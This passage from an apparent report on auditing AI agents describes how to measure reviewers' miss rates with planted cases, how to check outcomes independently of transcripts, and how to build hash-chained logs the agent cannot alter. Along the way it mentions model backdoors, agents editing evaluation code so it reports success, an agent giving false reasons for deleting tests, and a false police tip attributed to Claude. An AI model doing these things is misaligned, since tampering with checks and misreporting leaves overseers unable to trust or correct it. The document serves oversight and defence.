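Some harmful behaviour needs no concealment. Taylor and colleagues note that problems a model isn't aware of are usually much harder to catch. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. The model behaves normally until that input appears, and it has no plan for an auditor to detect.

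The argument from difficulty therefore seems fairly strong for large projects that need many steps and a lot of written planning, especially if several agents have to cooperate. It is weak for a single omission or one deliberately poor answer, because the agent has almost nothing to keep consistent.

### Planting cases to measure the misses

An organisation can measure how much its reviewers miss by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener presses a button if they spot it, and the software reveals that it was a test and records the result. The planted pictures also make targets less rare, which may help screeners stay alert.

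Suppose a company plants 60 bad runs among its ordinary ones and the reviewers find 51 of them, or 85%. With 60 cases, the true detection rate is probably between 74% and 92%. If the reviewers also found 17 real bad runs in the same period, the best estimate of the total is 17/0.85 = 20, so they probably missed about three. But if reviewers catch real bad runs only half as often as planted ones, the total is about 40, and they missed about 23.

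Planted runs should cover each cause of misses separately, because a good average can hide a complete failure on omissions or drift. Each cause needs many cases, since reviewers who find all ten planted omissions may still be missing as many as 26% of omissions. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5%, they would have to find 59 out of 59. Doing this for all seven causes would take 413 planted cases.

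Good cases also take a lot of work to make. Sun and colleagues planted 500 changes in software projects, and each one needed a new test that failed only when the change was in place. Even after two rounds of review, people agreed on the explanations for only 468 of them. The changes were also hard to find. The best of the eight models the team tried as monitors scored 0.71 out of 1 for pointing to the right lines, even with help from the team's software.

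Real incidents can also serve as test cases. After the police tip, Anthropic built tools that blocked every incident in its October report when tested, according to Bot Mutiny. That is a sensible minimum, but new cases that a separate team wrote and kept secret would be a better test.

### Checking the outcome without the transcript

An outcome check compares the result of a run with the real state of the world, regardless of what the transcript contains. For example, a reviewer can run the original 240 tests, compare the files from before and after the run, repeat an experiment from the original data, or ask a bank which payments it received. These checks work equally well whether the agent was careless or dishonest. They are also the most direct way to find omissions, because they can reveal a missing backup even when the report is convincing.

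The agent must not be able to influence the check. Kirgis and colleagues list cases where agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of the result. In the delivery example, the company would need to keep a copy of the 240 tests where the agent could not edit it.

Passing a check doesn't prove that the work is good. The changes that Sun and colleagues planted all got past the existing tests, and Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass a well-known coding test. Original research may have no answer to compare with, and repeating the work could take as long as doing it the first time.

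Outcome checks also miss harm done on the way to a correct result, such as an agent reading private messages it had no need to open. And they only work if someone thinks to look in the right place. The false tip was in the Philadelphia police department's records from the first night, but nobody at Anthropic had a reason to ask the police whether Claude had contacted them.

### Records the agent cannot change

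A company can have separate software record each tool call as it passes from the agent to the outside world, and store the record on a machine the agent can't reach. It can also make later changes detectable. The logging software gives each entry $r_i$ a fingerprint $h_i$, a short code that it calculates from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

$H$ is a hash function, a calculation for which it is practically impossible to find two different inputs with the same result. If someone alters entry 200 of a 400-entry log, fingerprint 200 and every later fingerprint change. An auditor who has kept a copy of the last fingerprint somewhere safe can recalculate the chain and see that its last fingerprint no longer matches the copy.

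This shows only that nobody changed the log after the software wrote it. If the agent gave a false reason for deleting the tests, the log still contains that false reason. The log also omits any action that bypassed the logging software. To find such gaps, an auditor needs a record from another source, such as the network's list of connections or the message board that showed how many transcripts were missing in the Hugging Face investigation.

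The log should also record what the agent received. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the software around it doesn't pass it all the error messages. A reviewer who saw the full list of errors would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies running agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agents' tools, and make them available to investigators on request.

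Keeping all this takes storage and also creates a privacy risk. Prompts, browsing histories and chains of thought can contain private information, which is one reason public databases of AI incidents usually lack them. A company that keeps a copy the agent can't alter also has to protect the customer messages and passwords in that copy.
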